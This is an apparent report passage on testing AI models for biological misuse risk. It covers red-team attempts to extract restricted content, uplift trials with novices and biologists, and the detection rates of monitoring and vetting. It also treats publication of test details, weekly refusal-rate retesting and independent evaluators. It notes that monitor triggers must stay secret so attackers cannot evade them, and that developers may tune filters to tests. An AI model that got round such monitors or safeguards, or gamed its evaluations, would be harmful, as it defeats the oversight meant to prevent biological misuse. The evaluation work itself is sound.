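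A red team spends a fixed number of hours trying to get the public version to answer 200 restricted requests. Experts who grade the answers blind find usable content in three (1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%). In a trial with 200 novices in each group, 10% succeed without AI, 12% with the assistant and 12% with the open-weight model. The 90% interval for the difference between the assistant and no AI runs from about −3 to +7 points, which excludes a gain of 10 points. On these results the public version passes, at least against attackers who try no harder than the red team did.

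The laboratory version raises trained biologists' success from 40% to 62%, with 50 people in each group. The 90% interval for the gain is wide, from about 6 to 38 percentage points, but some gain is likely. Customers will pay for this gain, so it can't by itself justify cancelling the product. The decision has to depend on whether someone who would misuse the product can get access to it, and how soon the company would notice.

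Monitoring detects 36 of 40 simulated projects, half of them within four days. The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 76% to 97%, so its lower end is just above the company's requirement. Vetting does worse, approving two of 30 false applications (7%), and the true rate could be as high as 22%. The company therefore gives the laboratory version only to a few institutions that it has checked in person, and rebuilds its application process. The new process would have to reject 59 false applications in a row to show that it approves fewer than 5% of them.

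The specialists then consider whether the trial tested the steps where people attempting misuse would get stuck. They judge that a lone novice would mostly struggle to obtain materials and produce anything usable, and that the harmless project covered production. They expect a trained person with a laboratory to get stuck later, on design problems and unexplained failures, which the trial included only briefly. The company therefore adds a longer project for experts before it expands the laboratory version.

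The estimate of risk is the weakest part of the plan. Suppose the public version has ten misusers, the trial results are consistent with a gain of up to 7 percentage points, and someone who completes the tested task still has one chance in 1,000 of completing everything else. The expected number of extra attacks is then at most 10 × 0.07 × 0.001 = 0.0007. If screening failed and the chance of completing everything else rose to one in 50, the upper limit would be 0.014, or 20 times as high. The company could not detect that change by testing its assistant. But it can arrange for the people who run the screening to warn it of a failure, and decide beforehand which functions it would then withdraw.

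### What to publish

Some details of these tests could help an attacker, but keeping them secret makes a weak test hard to recognise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that public reports explain in general terms how an evaluation worked and say whether it was a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial. For a benchmark, it recommends including one example question with any hazardous detail removed, such as the name of a virus. If the benchmark is public, it recommends that companies describe their methods in full. These recommendations predate the STREAM standard. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined contained an example question.

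Ho and Berg doubt that the risk of helping attackers explains everything that companies withhold. Their doubt seems justified for figures such as the number of participants, which would not help anyone make a weapon.

Monitoring needs more secrecy than a benchmark does, because someone who knew exactly what triggers an alarm could avoid it. But a company could publish the number of simulated projects, the share it detected, how long detection took and the false-alarm rate among biologists without revealing any trigger. An independent evaluator could inspect the triggers in private and state publicly whether the simulated projects were realistic.

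### When to test again

Refusal rates can change within weeks, so test results from a product's release date soon become outdated. A company should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, filters, system prompt, tools or vetting rules. Events outside the company can also make results outdated, for example when a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model or a DNA supplier changes its screening.

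Repeating every test would be too slow and expensive. The company in the example could run a fixed set of 300 hazardous and 300 benign prompts through every access path each week. If the usual refusal rate on hazardous prompts is 95%, chance alone would move a weekly result by only about 2.5 points either way, so a fall to 85% would stand out. The company could test the monitoring every few months, and repeat human trials when the cheaper tests show a large gain or the model takes over a step that people used to do. Some of the weekly prompts should stay secret and change over time, or the developer may end up tuning its filters to the test.

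### Independent evaluators

A company that runs all of these tests itself also decides how thorough they are. SecureBio says that some developers already give outside evaluators access to their models, but the amount of access varies, companies often define the scope of the tests, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. It recommends independent biological tests for every model that the US government buys or deploys. Under its proposal, developers that submit to testing and address the risks would get some protection from legal liability. SecureBio carries out such tests, so it would probably gain work from this policy. The legal protection could also reward a company for passing a very narrow test, unless the evaluator sets the scope.

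According to SecureBio, officials feared that people could circumvent the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. If the government had already agreed on tests and thresholds, it would have had a better basis for deciding whether to restrict the model.

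Governments' capacity to evaluate AI models is growing. In the United States, Guerra worked at NIST, the federal standards agency, before she joined RAND, and helped to build the government's ability to evaluate models for national security. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models directly. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has hired outside evaluators. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological tests for the Office over three years, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The work includes new tests to fill gaps in current coverage and studies that compare models with human experts. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

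Few organisations have the expertise for this work, so the same ones fill several roles. SecureBio writes benchmarks, tests models for OpenAI and works for two governments. GovAI, which proposed the common standard, and Nemesys Insights, which helped create the bacterial threat benchmark, both belong to the European consortium. If these groups share a mistaken assumption about where attackers get stuck, it could end up in the tests, the standard and the official evaluation. Governments could reduce that risk by paying teams to try to reproduce the results of tests they did not help design.

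Evaluators in different countries also need to know when their results are comparable. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, set up their working group for this purpose, with technical input from SecureBio and experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. The group plans to develop shared terms and a minimum set of details for every report, and to separate findings about capability from the conclusions they support about biological risk. Its reporting conventions will be voluntary, so a government that wants consistent reports would have to require them in its own contracts or rules.
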